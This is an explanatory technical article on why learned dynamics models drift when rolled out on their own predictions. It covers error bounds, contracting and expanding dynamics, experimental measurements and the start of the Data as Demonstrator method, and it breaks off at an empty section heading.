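# Compounding error in multi-step rollouts of learned dynamics models

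## Why does a learned model drift when it runs on its own predictions?

A dynamics model takes a system's current state and an action and predicts the next state. Engineers can sometimes derive such a model from the laws of physics, but a learned dynamics model is fitted to data, usually by training a neural network on recordings of the system in motion. To predict more than one step ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the predicted state back in as the next input. Every input after the first contains the errors of earlier predictions, so the error tends to grow with the length of the forecast. Researchers call this compounding error. It can make a model that is very accurate one step ahead useless for longer forecasts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) still lists it among the field's open challenges.

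### States, actions and rollouts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by collecting rewards. In a standard exercise, a motor pushes a cart left or right on a short track to keep a pole hinged to the top of the cart from falling. The state is the information that describes the system at one moment, in this case four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action is the push. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from a state. The reward is a number that scores each step, such as 1 while the pole stands and 0 once it has fallen. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy.

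A deterministic dynamics model returns a single next state, while a stochastic one returns a probability distribution over next states, from which a simulation draws a sample at each step. The distribution is useful even for deterministic systems, because whatever a model leaves out will look random. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) notes that Atari games are fully deterministic, yet people who play them often take them for random. A dynamics model is usually called a world model when it covers a whole environment, often from camera images, and someone plans with it or trains a policy inside it.

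Training normally goes one step at a time. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the loss for a stochastic model $M$ and $N$ recorded trajectories of $T$ steps each. Leaving out the reward, which the model can predict as well, it reads

$$\ell(M) = -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Minimising this loss makes the recorded next states as probable as possible under the model. For a deterministic model, the equivalent is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states. The conditioning state $s_t$ is always a real state from the recordings. The error of a prediction from a real state is called the one-step error. In text and video modelling, supplying the true past at every step is called teacher forcing.

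A rollout drops that support after the first step. For a deterministic model $f$ it runs

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+2}=f(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad \hat s_{t+3}=f(\hat s_{t+2},a_{t+2}),\ \dots$$

where the hats mark predictions. To measure the drift, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) takes the squared error between predicted and true state at each step separately, after rescaling the state so that positions and velocities count alike. The result is a curve of error against steps ahead, where the training loss gives only its first point.

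### What rollouts are for

Model predictive control (MPC) uses rollouts to choose actions at decision time. For the cart, the controller runs many possible sequences of, say, the next twenty pushes through the model and adds up the predicted rewards for each, often including an estimate of the final state's value. It executes the first push or the first few pushes of the best sequence, observes the resulting state of the real cart and pole, and plans again from there.

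Random shooting draws action sequences at random and keeps the one that scores best. The cross-entropy method refines this by drawing sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scoring them all by rollout, and refitting the distribution to the best few. It repeats these steps until the scores are good enough. If the model and the reward are differentiable, a planner can also use gradients, computing how the predicted total reward would change with each action and adjusting the whole sequence a little at a time. Murphy describes one such method, GP-MPC, which computes the gradient of expected reward with respect to the actions through a Gaussian-process model.

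Rollouts can also be used to train a policy. In Dyna, a scheme from 1990, the agent acts in the real environment and updates its model from the results. It then simulates more experience from states it has already visited, and trains its policy on both the real and simulated experience. Dreamer agents train the policy only on simulated experience. DreamerV4, the latest version in Murphy's survey, starts with a policy that imitates human players and improves it entirely inside a world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play.

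The remaining use is to estimate values. Talvitie analyses a simple planner that runs a batch of rollouts for each candidate action, picks all later actions by a fixed rule (commonly at random), and averages the rewards. The agent then takes the action with the highest average.

Drift harms some uses of a learned model more than others. Model predictive control (MPC) restarts the simulation from the real state at each new observation, so errors build up only over the length of one plan. A policy trained inside the simulation gets no such correction, and it carries whatever it learned from the inaccurate later steps of a rollout into the real system.

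### A small error, an unfamiliar input, a worse prediction

Suppose the recordings of the cart show the pole wobbling within a few degrees of upright, and the model's first prediction is off by a tenth of a degree. The physics amplifies this error because a pole that leans slightly further falls slightly faster, so the rollout would move away from the true path even if every later prediction were perfect. The error also makes later predictions worse, because the model takes its own predictions as input. After several steps, the four numbers may form a combination that the recordings never contained, such as a large lean with the wrong angular velocity. The network then has to extrapolate, so it makes larger errors than it does on states like those in the recordings, and these errors push the next input even further from the recorded data.

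Inherited error and fresh error are worth separating because the usual theorems hold the fresh error fixed. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, bounds the total error by a sum that depends on how strongly the true system stretches small differences, provided the one-step error stays under one limit at every state the rollout visits. Low training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only recorded states. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the same feedback loop in robot motions learned from demonstration, and attributes it to training the system on single steps and then running it for many. The paper calls this covariate shift. In sequence and video modelling, the mismatch between training on real histories and running on self-generated ones is called exposure bias.

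In Talvitie's Shooter game, a seemingly small flaw is enough to make a model drift. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets near the top. A bullet costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns 10 more. The bullseyes slide back and forth, so when one is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it will move next. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't predict the bullseyes correctly, though it can predict everything else exactly. The model class is therefore misspecified, meaning that no available model matches the true dynamics. The flaw looks minor because an agent could still score by hitting the targets anywhere.

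Talvitie then rolls out the model with the lowest one-step error that the class allows. The bullseyes are wrong in the second image, which makes it unlike any image the game produces and therefore unlike any in the training data. In the third image, the errors spread to other pixels. After a few more steps, the model gives a low probability to the targets existing at all, so it is useless for deciding where to shoot. Another model in the same class makes the same errors on real images, so testing on real states can't distinguish them. But the second model makes reasonable predictions from distorted images and supports planning well.

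### Model-induced and planner-induced shift

In Shooter, the model's own predictions produce the unfamiliar inputs. The difference between real states and the predicted states on which the model has to operate is called model-induced shift. Real states can also be unfamiliar. The training data may come from an expert or an old controller, for example, and a new plan or policy may lead the system to states that the old one never reached. The difference between the states in the training data and those reached under the new plan or policy is called planner-induced shift.

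Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a helicopter. If the model is learned from flights close to a desired trajectory, such as an expert's, the policy computed from it can stray into regions where the model is inaccurate, and the helicopter is then controlled poorly. Roughly, their bound says that the new policy is worse than any other policy by at most the planner's suboptimality plus the model's average training error times a mismatch factor. This factor depends on the largest ratio between how often a policy reaches a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the training data. If the policy reaches a pair that is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell consider this worst case likely in practice, because when a model underestimates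 the cost of a poorly sampled region, planning favors policies that go there, which others call model exploitation.

Their remedy is to collect new real data in each round, half from a fixed exploration source, such as expert flights, and half from running the current policy on the real system. They then refit the model to all the data collected so far and compute a new policy. Control engineers had long done something similar by hand.

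More real data would do little for Shooter. The agent could record a million more games without seeing a half-erased target, and the model class could not represent the bullseyes anyway. For the helicopter, training the model on its own rollouts from the old flights would not help, because they contain no information about how the helicopter behaves in attitudes those flights never included. A practitioner can distinguish the two problems by measuring the one-step error on real states that the new policy reached. A large error there suggests planner-induced shift. If that error is small but long rollouts from the same states are still inaccurate, errors are growing through the feedback loop, either because of model-induced shift or because the system itself magnifies small differences. Many projects will have both kinds of shift.

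### The parallel with behavioural cloning

Imitation learning researchers had already encountered this loop. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that maps the states an expert visits to the actions the expert takes. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the known result that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. The bound is quadratic in $T$ because the policy can err at any step, and one error can cause mistakes at all the remaining steps.

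They also cite a case, published by Kääriäinen in 2006, that has no actions in it at all and so comes closer to a dynamics model. A predictor learns to give the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then runs on its own output. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ items is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

The formula applies to a yes-or-no sequence in which each new error flips the output and the flip lasts until another error reverses it. With an error rate of 1% and 100 items, it gives about 29 mistakes. The same predictor would make one mistake on average if it were given the correct previous item at every step.

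Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy for imitation learning. It trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, runs that policy, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state the policy reached. It adds the answers to the data set, trains the next policy on all the data so far, and repeats. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that some policy in the class does well on the accumulated states and that recovering from one wrong action adds at most a bounded amount to the total loss.

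The problem has the same form as imitation learning, with the dynamics model in place of the policy, predicted states in place of actions, and the real system in place of the expert. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) based their method, Data as Demonstrator, on this correspondence in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*.

The parallel fails at the step where DAgger has an expert label the states the learner reached. A cloned policy acts in real dynamics, so the expert can label even the unusual states it reaches. In a kart-racing game that Ross and colleagues used as one of their tests, a human driver can still say which way to turn after a bad policy has steered the kart off the track. A model's rollout may instead reach a state that cannot occur, which has no correct next state. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*,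 gives a similar example for rewards. In a rollout of the game Shooter, a bullet hits a target and the model garbles the resulting image. No amount of real data can determine the reward for that image, and even a flawless reward function could give it any value, since the function only has to be right about images the game can produce. The best value for planning would probably be 20, the score for a bullseye, but that value would suit only this flawed model.

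How often a model predicts an impossible state presumably depends on how it represents the state. If it describes a cart and pole with four numbers, most wrong predictions are still configurations in which the real apparatus could be set up. If it predicts images, small errors in the pixels are enough to produce an image that matches no possible state.

The imitator needs an expert on call, but the modeller already has a partial substitute in the recording, which shows what the real system did at each step. Suppose the pole really leaned 2.0 degrees at step $t$ and 2.3 degrees at step $t+1$, while the rollout has it at 3.0 degrees at step $t$. The modeller can train the model to predict the recorded 2.3 when given the predicted 3.0. The recorded 2.3 is called the time-aligned target.

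The recorded next state may not be the right target. A real pole leaning 3.0 degrees and falling would lean further a moment later, so a model trained to predict the recorded state from that position learns to return to the recording rather than to follow the physics. The target is worse when the environment is random. In an example from Talvitie, a coin lands heads in the environment but tails in the simulation, and then stays as it fell. A perfect model would predict that tails remains tails, but the time-aligned target is heads, so the correct prediction is counted as an error.

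## How fast does the error grow?

Each step of a rollout adds a new error and also increases or shrinks the existing error. A falling pole, as described above, magnifies an error in its angle. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so an error in its starting position fades. How fast a rollout's error grows depends largely on which of these cases the system and its model resemble.

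### One recursion, derived two ways

Let $f$ be the model, $f^*$ the true system, and $e_t=\|\hat s_t-s_t\|$ the distance between the predicted and real states at step $t$ when the model and the system receive the same actions. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any given action, it multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. With $L=1.1$, two states 1 centimetre apart end up at most 1.1 centimetres apart one step later.

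The error at the next step is the distance between $f(\hat s_t,a_t)$ and $f^*(s_t,a_t)$, which differ both in the function and in the input. The usual proof goes through an intermediate point that differs from each of them in only one respect, and adds the two distances. One candidate is the model's prediction from the real state:

$$e_{t+1}\le\underbrace{\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most }L_f\,e_t}+\underbrace{\|f(s_t,a_t)-f^*(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{model's error on a real state}}$$

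The other candidate is what the true system would do from the predicted state:

$$e_{t+1}\le\underbrace{\|f^*(\hat s_t,a_t)-f^*(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most }L_{f^*}\,e_t}+\underbrace{\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f^*(\hat s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{model's error on a predicted state}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is a ceiling on the fresh error at every step, both inequalities take the form $e_{t+1}\le Le_t+\varepsilon$. From an exact starting state this gives $e_1\le\varepsilon$, then $e_2\le\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$, and after $t$ steps

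$$e_t\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

An error $e_0$ in the starting state adds $L^te_0$, a term that *SJEPA* (2026) includes in its version of the bound.

Papers differ in which constant they use. *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, uses the model's constant and the model's error on real states. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) uses the system's constant and makes the strong assumption that the model's error stays below $\varepsilon$ at every state and action, so it doesn't matter whether the new error comes from a real or a predicted state.

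If the bound uses the model's constant, the modeller should train on real states as usual but also keep the model smooth, so that a small error in the input makes only a small difference to the output. However, smoothness can reduce accuracy. Nearby states of a falling pole move apart, but a model with a constant below 1 brings them together, so it can't be accurate one step ahead.

When the bound uses the system's constant $L_{f^*}$, training can't change the amplification, because $L_{f^*}$ is a property of the cart and pole. Training can reduce the error on predicted states by including states from the model's own rollouts, as Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay both do. The difficulty, again, is finding the right target $f^*(\hat s_t,a_t)$.

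Both bounds hold, but they can divide the error very differently, as the time-aligned target shows. A model trained on that target learns to predict the recorded 2.3 degrees from both the real 2.0 and the simulated 3.0. Because it maps two inputs a degree apart to the same output, its constant there is close to zero, and the bound that uses this constant counts almost no inherited error. The bound that uses the system's constant counts the model's whole departure from the physics at 3.0 degrees as fresh error.

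### Contracting, neutral and expanding dynamics

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound gives the following ceilings on the error:

| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When $L$ is below 1, the dynamics are contracting. Old errors shrink at each step, so the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, here 0.1. At $L=1$ the dynamics are neutral, and the errors simply add up. When $L$ is above 1, the dynamics are expanding, and the error bound grows exponentially. The three columns are still similar after ten steps, so a short test rollout may not be enough to identify which regime a model is in.

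*Beyond Myopic World Models* argues that constants above 1 are the norm in chaotic systems and in contact-heavy manipulation tasks. In manipulation, for example, a robot finger a millimetre too far to the left may miss the edge of a cup, and the states that follow then have little in common with those that would have followed contact.

A fitted model can be expanding even when the system it imitates is not. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues modelled a toy slot car from its position on the track, which an overhead camera recorded as a number between 0 and 1. They first fitted a linear model with subspace identification, a standard method in control engineering. The eigenvalues of a linear model's matrix give its long-run growth factors, and the model is unstable if any of them is larger than 1 in magnitude. The largest here was 1.0122. The motion of a car in a groove does not grow exponentially,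 so the instability came from the fit. An error that grows by 1.22% a step is 38 times as large after 300 steps. The root mean squared error was 0.0125 at 50 steps and 0.54 at 300, more than half the length of the track.

### Random systems and the Wasserstein distance

For a stochastic system, the rollout yields a probability distribution over states at each step, so the theorem needs a distance between distributions. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance you have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other.

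They support this choice with an example similar to this one. A system jumps left or right by 1.00 with equal probability, and the model's jumps have length 1.01. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the usual training loss for stochastic models, is infinite here because the model gives zero probability to what actually happens. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any one event, is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the model's jumps had length 500. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, which fits the intuition that the model is nearly right.

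Asadi and colleagues represent a stochastic model as a random choice among deterministic functions, with the probabilities depending on the action but not on the state. The constant $K_F$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any of these functions. If the one-step Wasserstein error is at most $\Delta$ from every state and for every action, then after $n$ steps

$$W\big(\text{model's distribution},\ \text{true distribution}\big)\le\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i},\qquad \bar K=\min(K_F,K_T),$$

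where $K_T$ is the constant of the true system. The proof is the two derivations above, carried over to distributions. Because $\Delta$ covers every state, real or predicted, both versions are available and the smaller constant wins. The bound can't be improved in general, since Asadi and colleagues show that it is tight for deterministic linear models. A system that multiplies its state by 1.1, with a model that does the same and adds 0.01, reaches the full error of 11.6 in 50 steps.

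They also bound the error in the value of a state. Let each reward $k$ steps ahead count $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, and let $K_R$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The estimated value is then off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)},$$

provided that $\gamma\bar K<1$, so that discounting outpaces the growth of the error. The condition is strict. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, $\bar K$ has to stay below about 1.0101, which the slot-car model already exceeds.

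The action sequence is fixed in this analysis, but in practice a policy often chooses actions from the current state. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of nearly the same form for that case, with a constant that depends on both the policy and the learned model. The policy matters when balancing a pole on a cart, for example, because a competent controller pushes the cart to bring a leaning pole back, which can make nearby trajectories converge when they would otherwise diverge.

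### Counting separations

A different argument needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a distance between states. Let $\varepsilon$ now bound the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, starting from the same state and action. We can then draw the two next states jointly, each from its own distribution, so that they are equal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Such a joint draw is called a coupling.

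If the simulation and the real system start in the same state and are coupled at each step for as long as they agree, the chance that they separate at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$. The argument uses the worst case for everything that happens after they separate.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected reward at step $t$ is then off by at most $t\varepsilon$, and over $H$ steps that begin with an exact first state the value is off by at most

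$$\varepsilon\,(0+1+2+\dots+(H-1))=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, this is 12.25 out of a possible 50. The quadratic growth in the horizon comes from the same counting argument as the $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes of behavioural cloning. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "horizon-squared compounding error" a major issue of model learning.

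The error in total reward can actually grow with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a controller never lets the pole fall, but the model has a 1% chance at every step of wrongly predicting a fall and no reward afterward, the true total is 50 and the model's expected total is 39.5, a gap of 10.5. The bound is slightly larger only because it adds up the probabilities of separating at each step without accounting for rollouts that have already separated.

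In the coupling argument, the two trajectories pass through the same real states until they separate. The model therefore only needs to be accurate on real states, and the bound can use its average error over the states the policy visits instead of its worst-case error. Ordinary training minimises something close to this average, provided that the recordings come from the same policy. But the argument counts any difference between the predicted and real states as a separation, however small. If a deterministic model predicts a pole angle of 2.31 degrees and the real angle is 2.30, the trajectories separate with probability 1 at the first step, and the bound becomes worthless. Continuous physical states call for a bound based on distance.

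### Why the bounds are often loose

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states, anywhere in the state space, and the bound applies this factor at every step. Asadi and colleagues give a simple example from a grid world. If two robots in neighbouring cells both try to move up and a wall stops one of them, they end up two cells apart, so the constant is 2 when distance is counted in cells. Over ten steps, the bound multiplies the one-step error by 1,023, although the grid may be only ten cells wide and most moves leave distances unchanged.

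Real errors rarely grow at the worst-case rate at every step. They may point in a direction in which the system contracts, or partly cancel one another. A bounded state space also caps the error. One can tighten the analysis by multiplying the stretch factors that actually occur along a trajectory or, as Talvitie does, by measuring the error on states the model produces.

The coupling bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a rollout never recovers from an error. For example, if a system tosses a fresh coin at every step and the model's coin is slightly biased, a wrong toss affects only that step's reward. The total error over 50 steps is then at most about 0.5, while the bound gives 12.25.

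A loose bound overestimates the error, but the bound can also underestimate it if practitioners use the average error on a test set as $\varepsilon$. When the formula uses the system's constant, $\varepsilon$ must be an upper limit on the error at the predicted states. In Talvitie's Shooter game, a model with low test error failed on exactly these states.

### Chaos limits even a nearly perfect model

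In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, although the motion as a whole stays bounded. Large improvements in a model therefore extend its useful forecasts only modestly. Suppose errors grow by 10% a step and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches 1. An initial error of 0.01 reaches that threshold in about 48 steps, and an initial error a thousand times smaller reaches it in about 121. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds about 24 steps, however accurate the model already is.

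Even if the model is identical to the true system, the term $L^te_0$ remains whenever the present state is measured inaccurately or the sensors don't record something relevant.

The classic example is a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\dot x=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(\eta-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\beta z.$$

The solution circles one centre for a while, then swings over to the other, at times that are hard to predict. Lambert, Pister and Calandra, in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on 100 noiseless trajectories of 500 steps and tested them on 100 new ones of 200 steps. The errors oscillated at a level set by the distance between the two centres and didn't grow without limit, roughly as expected when the simulation is circling one centre and the real system the other. In the trajectory the paper plots,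 the prediction runs ahead in time but keeps to the general pattern.

A forecast of this kind no longer predicts where the system will be at step 200, but it may still correctly predict how much time the system spends on each side. *SJEPA* therefore recommends testing long rollouts on divergence rates and, where appropriate, on the statistics of the region where the motion settles, as well as on the error at each step.

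### Lambert, Pister and Calandra's controlled experiments

The same paper contains the most systematic test of what makes errors compound. Its main instrument is an artificial system whose stability the experimenter can set:

$$\begin{aligned}u_{t+1}&=\rho\,u_t+c_1v_t+c_2w_t+b_1a_t+\text{noise}\\ v_{t+1}&=\rho\,v_t+c_3w_t+b_2a_t+\text{noise}\\ w_{t+1}&=\rho\,w_t+b_3a_t+\text{noise}\end{aligned}$$

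The state consists of $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the action $a_t$ is a single random number between −1 and 1. The coefficients $c_1,c_2,c_3$ and $b_1,b_2,b_3$ are random in the same range, and the noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The coefficients of $u$, $v$ and $w$ form a matrix whose three eigenvalues (called poles in control engineering) all equal $\rho$. The system is stable when $|\rho| < 1$. In most experiments, a network with two hidden layers learned from 100 trajectories and then predicted 100 new ones, given their true action sequences. A normalised error of 1 means the predictions are off by 100% on average.

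This system also shows that a Lipschitz constant can greatly overstate how fast the error grows. Suppose $\rho=0.5$, $c_1,c_2,c_3$ all equal 1, and every prediction adds an error of up to 0.01 to each of the three numbers. If distance means the largest error in any coordinate, the constant is 2.5, the sum of the matrix's top row, and the bound after 50 steps is about $5\times10^{17}$. Tracking each coordinate separately gives a much tighter bound. At each step, the third number's old error is halved and up to 0.01 is added, so its error never exceeds 0.02. The second number's error also includes error passed on from the third, but stays below 0.06, and the first number's error stays below 0.18.

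Lambert and colleagues found behaviour similar to what this second calculation suggests. With stable poles, the error fell over a short initial stretch and then stayed level instead of compounding. The exact pole value hardly mattered among clearly stable systems, and poles below 0.25 gave similar curves. As $\rho$ approached 1, the predictions deteriorated quickly, and beyond 1 the errors grew so fast that the team couldn't sensibly compute or plot them.

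The system determines the length of the initial stretch before the plateau. During this stretch, the starting state still affects the current state, and this effect shrinks with the powers of the matrix. It took about 5 steps to fall below 0.0001 with $\rho=0.01$, 22 with $\rho=0.5$ and 168 with $\rho=0.9$.

The recursion implies that error grows multiplicatively under expanding dynamics but not under contracting ones. The results above contradict a common description of compounding error, which treats the growth as multiplicative in general. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes small inaccuracies as accumulating "multiplicatively" over a rollout, although it also cites a bound on the return that grows only linearly with the rollout's length.

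The plateau is weaker evidence for long forecasts than it looks. Every trajectory had its own random matrices, so no network could learn what a push would do in a new trajectory, and Lambert and colleagues count this among the main sources of error. A model that always predicts zero also did about as well as the neural networks on this system. A stable system soon settles near zero apart from the random pushes, so the error of this constant prediction levels off too. Lambert and colleagues also note that the error usually levels off when predictions are already useless for control.

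#### Noise, dimension, data and model type

More noise raised the level of the error but didn't make it grow faster. Removing the default noise changed little, because the unlearnable effect of the pushes contributed more to the error than the noise did. Setting that effect to zero reduced the error by a factor of about 100.

They then enlarged the state from 3 numbers to 9, 27 and 81 while keeping $\rho$ at 0.5. The error rose rapidly even though the eigenvalues hadn't changed. The worst-case calculation above suggests why: each coordinate inherits errors from all those below it, and each added coordinate triples the upper bound. When they limited the row sums to 3, as in the original system, extra dimensions raised the starting error but no longer made it compound faster. Neither the row sum nor the eigenvalue is an adequate summary, because the row sum greatly overstates the growth in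 the small system and the eigenvalue fails to capture it in the large one.

The amount of data had little effect. On the artificial system, the networks stopped improving after about 10 training trajectories. The error depended more on which states the data covered. On the robot tasks, the controllers steered towards fixed targets, so later states were more alike and better represented in the data, and the one-step error fell along the trajectory.

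The simulated robot tasks were a cartpole with 4 state variables, a quadrotor with 9, and a reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a random point) with 15. The cartpole and the quadrotor both must balance around an unstable position, and their error curves were more like each other than like the reacher's. In many of these simulations, the errors grew at first and then levelled off or grew slowly.

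Model type affected the error, but the ranking varied from task to task, and no type was best on all of them. The comparison covered single networks and ensembles of five that output probability distributions, as well as networks that predict the next state and networks that predict the change in state. Using a far smaller network, or a larger one, made little difference on the artificial system. For the reacher, replacing each joint angle with its sine and cosine helped, which removes the jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

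When the controller chose its actions from the predicted states instead of using the recorded actions, the error on all three robot tasks rose roughly tenfold, because wrong predictions led to wrong actions, which led to still worse predictions. A controller could in principle have the opposite effect and pull the simulation and the real system together, as in the contraction bound. A test with recorded actions can therefore underestimate the error of a model that will later be used to simulate a policy.

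The experiments also used recordings from real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking quadruped. The quadrotor model predicted better when it learned from data sampled less often. A longer time step makes the dynamics more unstable per step, but it requires fewer predictions to cover the same time, and the real movement between measurements is larger relative to the sensor noise. This makes it hard to compare growth per step between models with different time steps.

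Lambert and colleagues conclude that the dynamics of the system often matter more than the design or training of the model.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later measurements also show that error need not grow multiplicatively, but in them the growth depends more on the model. *SmallWorlds* (2025) ran four world models in the same simple environments. The error of one, MoSim, started low and then grew exponentially, while the error of the other three changed much less with rollout length. MoSim computes each state only from the previous one, which the paper suggests may leave it little ability to correct itself. The others may gradually lose the details of the trajectory and fall back on general patterns of motion. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest.

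The contrast is sharper in graph world models, which predict the state of a network of linked items such as tools, tasks or agents. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same recursion for a network with fixed links. The amplification factor there multiplies the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links by the norms of the model's weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Song and Cai tested six kinds of model on seven artificial networks of 50 nodes, from a simple chain to one in which every node is linked to every other.

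The estimated factors ranged from 8.7 for the chain to 225 for the fully linked network. Even the smallest would allow an error to grow by a factor of about $10^{30}$ in 32 steps. But the median squared error after 32 steps was 0.0005 on the chain and 0.00017 on the fully linked network, which had the largest factor but the smallest error. For five of the six kinds of model, the median error fell sharply over the first 8 steps and then stayed nearly level up to step 48. For one of these, a message-passing network, the error was 0.0018 after one step, 0.0002 after 8, and 0.00027 after 48.

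These medians are poorly described by the statement in Song and Cai's abstract that rollout error increases with the horizon. A separate test explains them better. When they disturbed a node in the fixed-link setting, the disturbance quickly died out, so the dynamics were contracting despite factors far above 1.

The sixth model, a plain graph convolutional network, showed the kind of error growth that the theory allows for. On a star-shaped network, its mean error was 0.11 after one step, 24 after 4, about a million after 8 and $4\times10^{15}$ after 16. Its error also grew with the density of links. On random networks, its error after 32 steps rose from 0.22 to $2\times10^{31}$ as the largest eigenvalue went from 2.5 to 10.5, while two other models stayed near 0.0005. All the models simulated the same system, so the growth came from the graph convolutional network itself. Perhaps the models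 in Lambert and colleagues' comparison were too similar to show such a difference.

Song and Cai's attempts to repair the plain network also test the advice to keep a model smooth. Without repair, 10 of its 21 runs diverged. Capping the norms of the weight matrices reduced this to 4, but the median error at 32 steps was still 0.36, over a thousand times that of their best model. Weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero, also left 4 divergent runs and produced a model that predicted almost the same thing whatever its input, which is an easy way to get a small Lipschitz constant.

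When the links between nodes change and the model has to predict them, errors in the node states cause errors in the predicted links, which in turn cause errors in the next node states. Song and Cai put the effects of each kind of error on itself and on the other into a matrix whose largest eigenvalue gives the joint growth factor. Suppose that each kind of error alone shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step, and that each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. The joint factor is then 1.1. With new errors of 0.01 at every step, the upper bound on the error at 50 steps rises from 0.10 without the cross-influences to 11.6 with them, although neither part is unstable by itself. In 36 paired comparisons, training on changing links reduced the error at 32 steps every time, by a factor of 11 on average. Song and Cai also report that the joint factor exceeded both separate factors in all 108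 trained models, but this adds no evidence, since it follows from the algebra whenever both cross-influences are positive.

Architecture can also limit the growth directly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a network that predicts the change in state and applies layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed overall size. This caps how far each step can move the predicted state, so its distance from the start grows at most linearly with the number of steps, even if the model pushes nearby states apart. The cap prevents an explosion but doesn't make the prediction accurate, because a predicted state can be badly wrong without being far from the start.

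*SkyJEPA* (2026) measured how fast the error grows for a quadrotor. Its model predicts in a latent space, a compressed description of the state that the network learns. Around step 30, the error in position and orientation was growing by about 0.06 per step, compared with 0.14 for a baseline model. Neither model's error had levelled off by then, which fits a quadrotor's need for constant correction to stay in the air.

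A flat error curve can also conceal a failure. *LeHami* (2026) splits the squared error of a rollout into parts. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the true values, $\hat\sigma$ the spread of the predictions, and $r$ the correlation between them. Then

$$\text{mean squared error}=(\text{difference in means})^2+(\hat\sigma-r\sigma)^2+(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

The middle term is large when predictions vary too little, which the paper calls collapse. The last term is large when predictions move at the wrong times or in the wrong direction. For a mass on a spring, two unconstrained models followed the rhythm of the motion, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, but their swings were too small, which accounted for 79% and 83% of their error in position. Collapse accounted for only 5% of the error in LeHami's own model, which builds in a structural property of frictionless mechanics. For a frictionless pendulum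 at step 30, most of the error came from lost correlation, meaning that the simulated pendulums still swung but were out of time with the real one. Lost correlation accounted for 98% of the error in a competing model, LeWM, which kept about the right amount of movement, and 87% of the error in LeHami's model.

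## How does Data as Demonstrator correct the drift?

A better architecture can slow the growth of errors, but the training data still contain only real states. Data as Demonstrator, which Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the model's own predicted states to the training set. It needs no new recordings and works with many kinds of regression, including some that are not differentiable.

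### The algorithm

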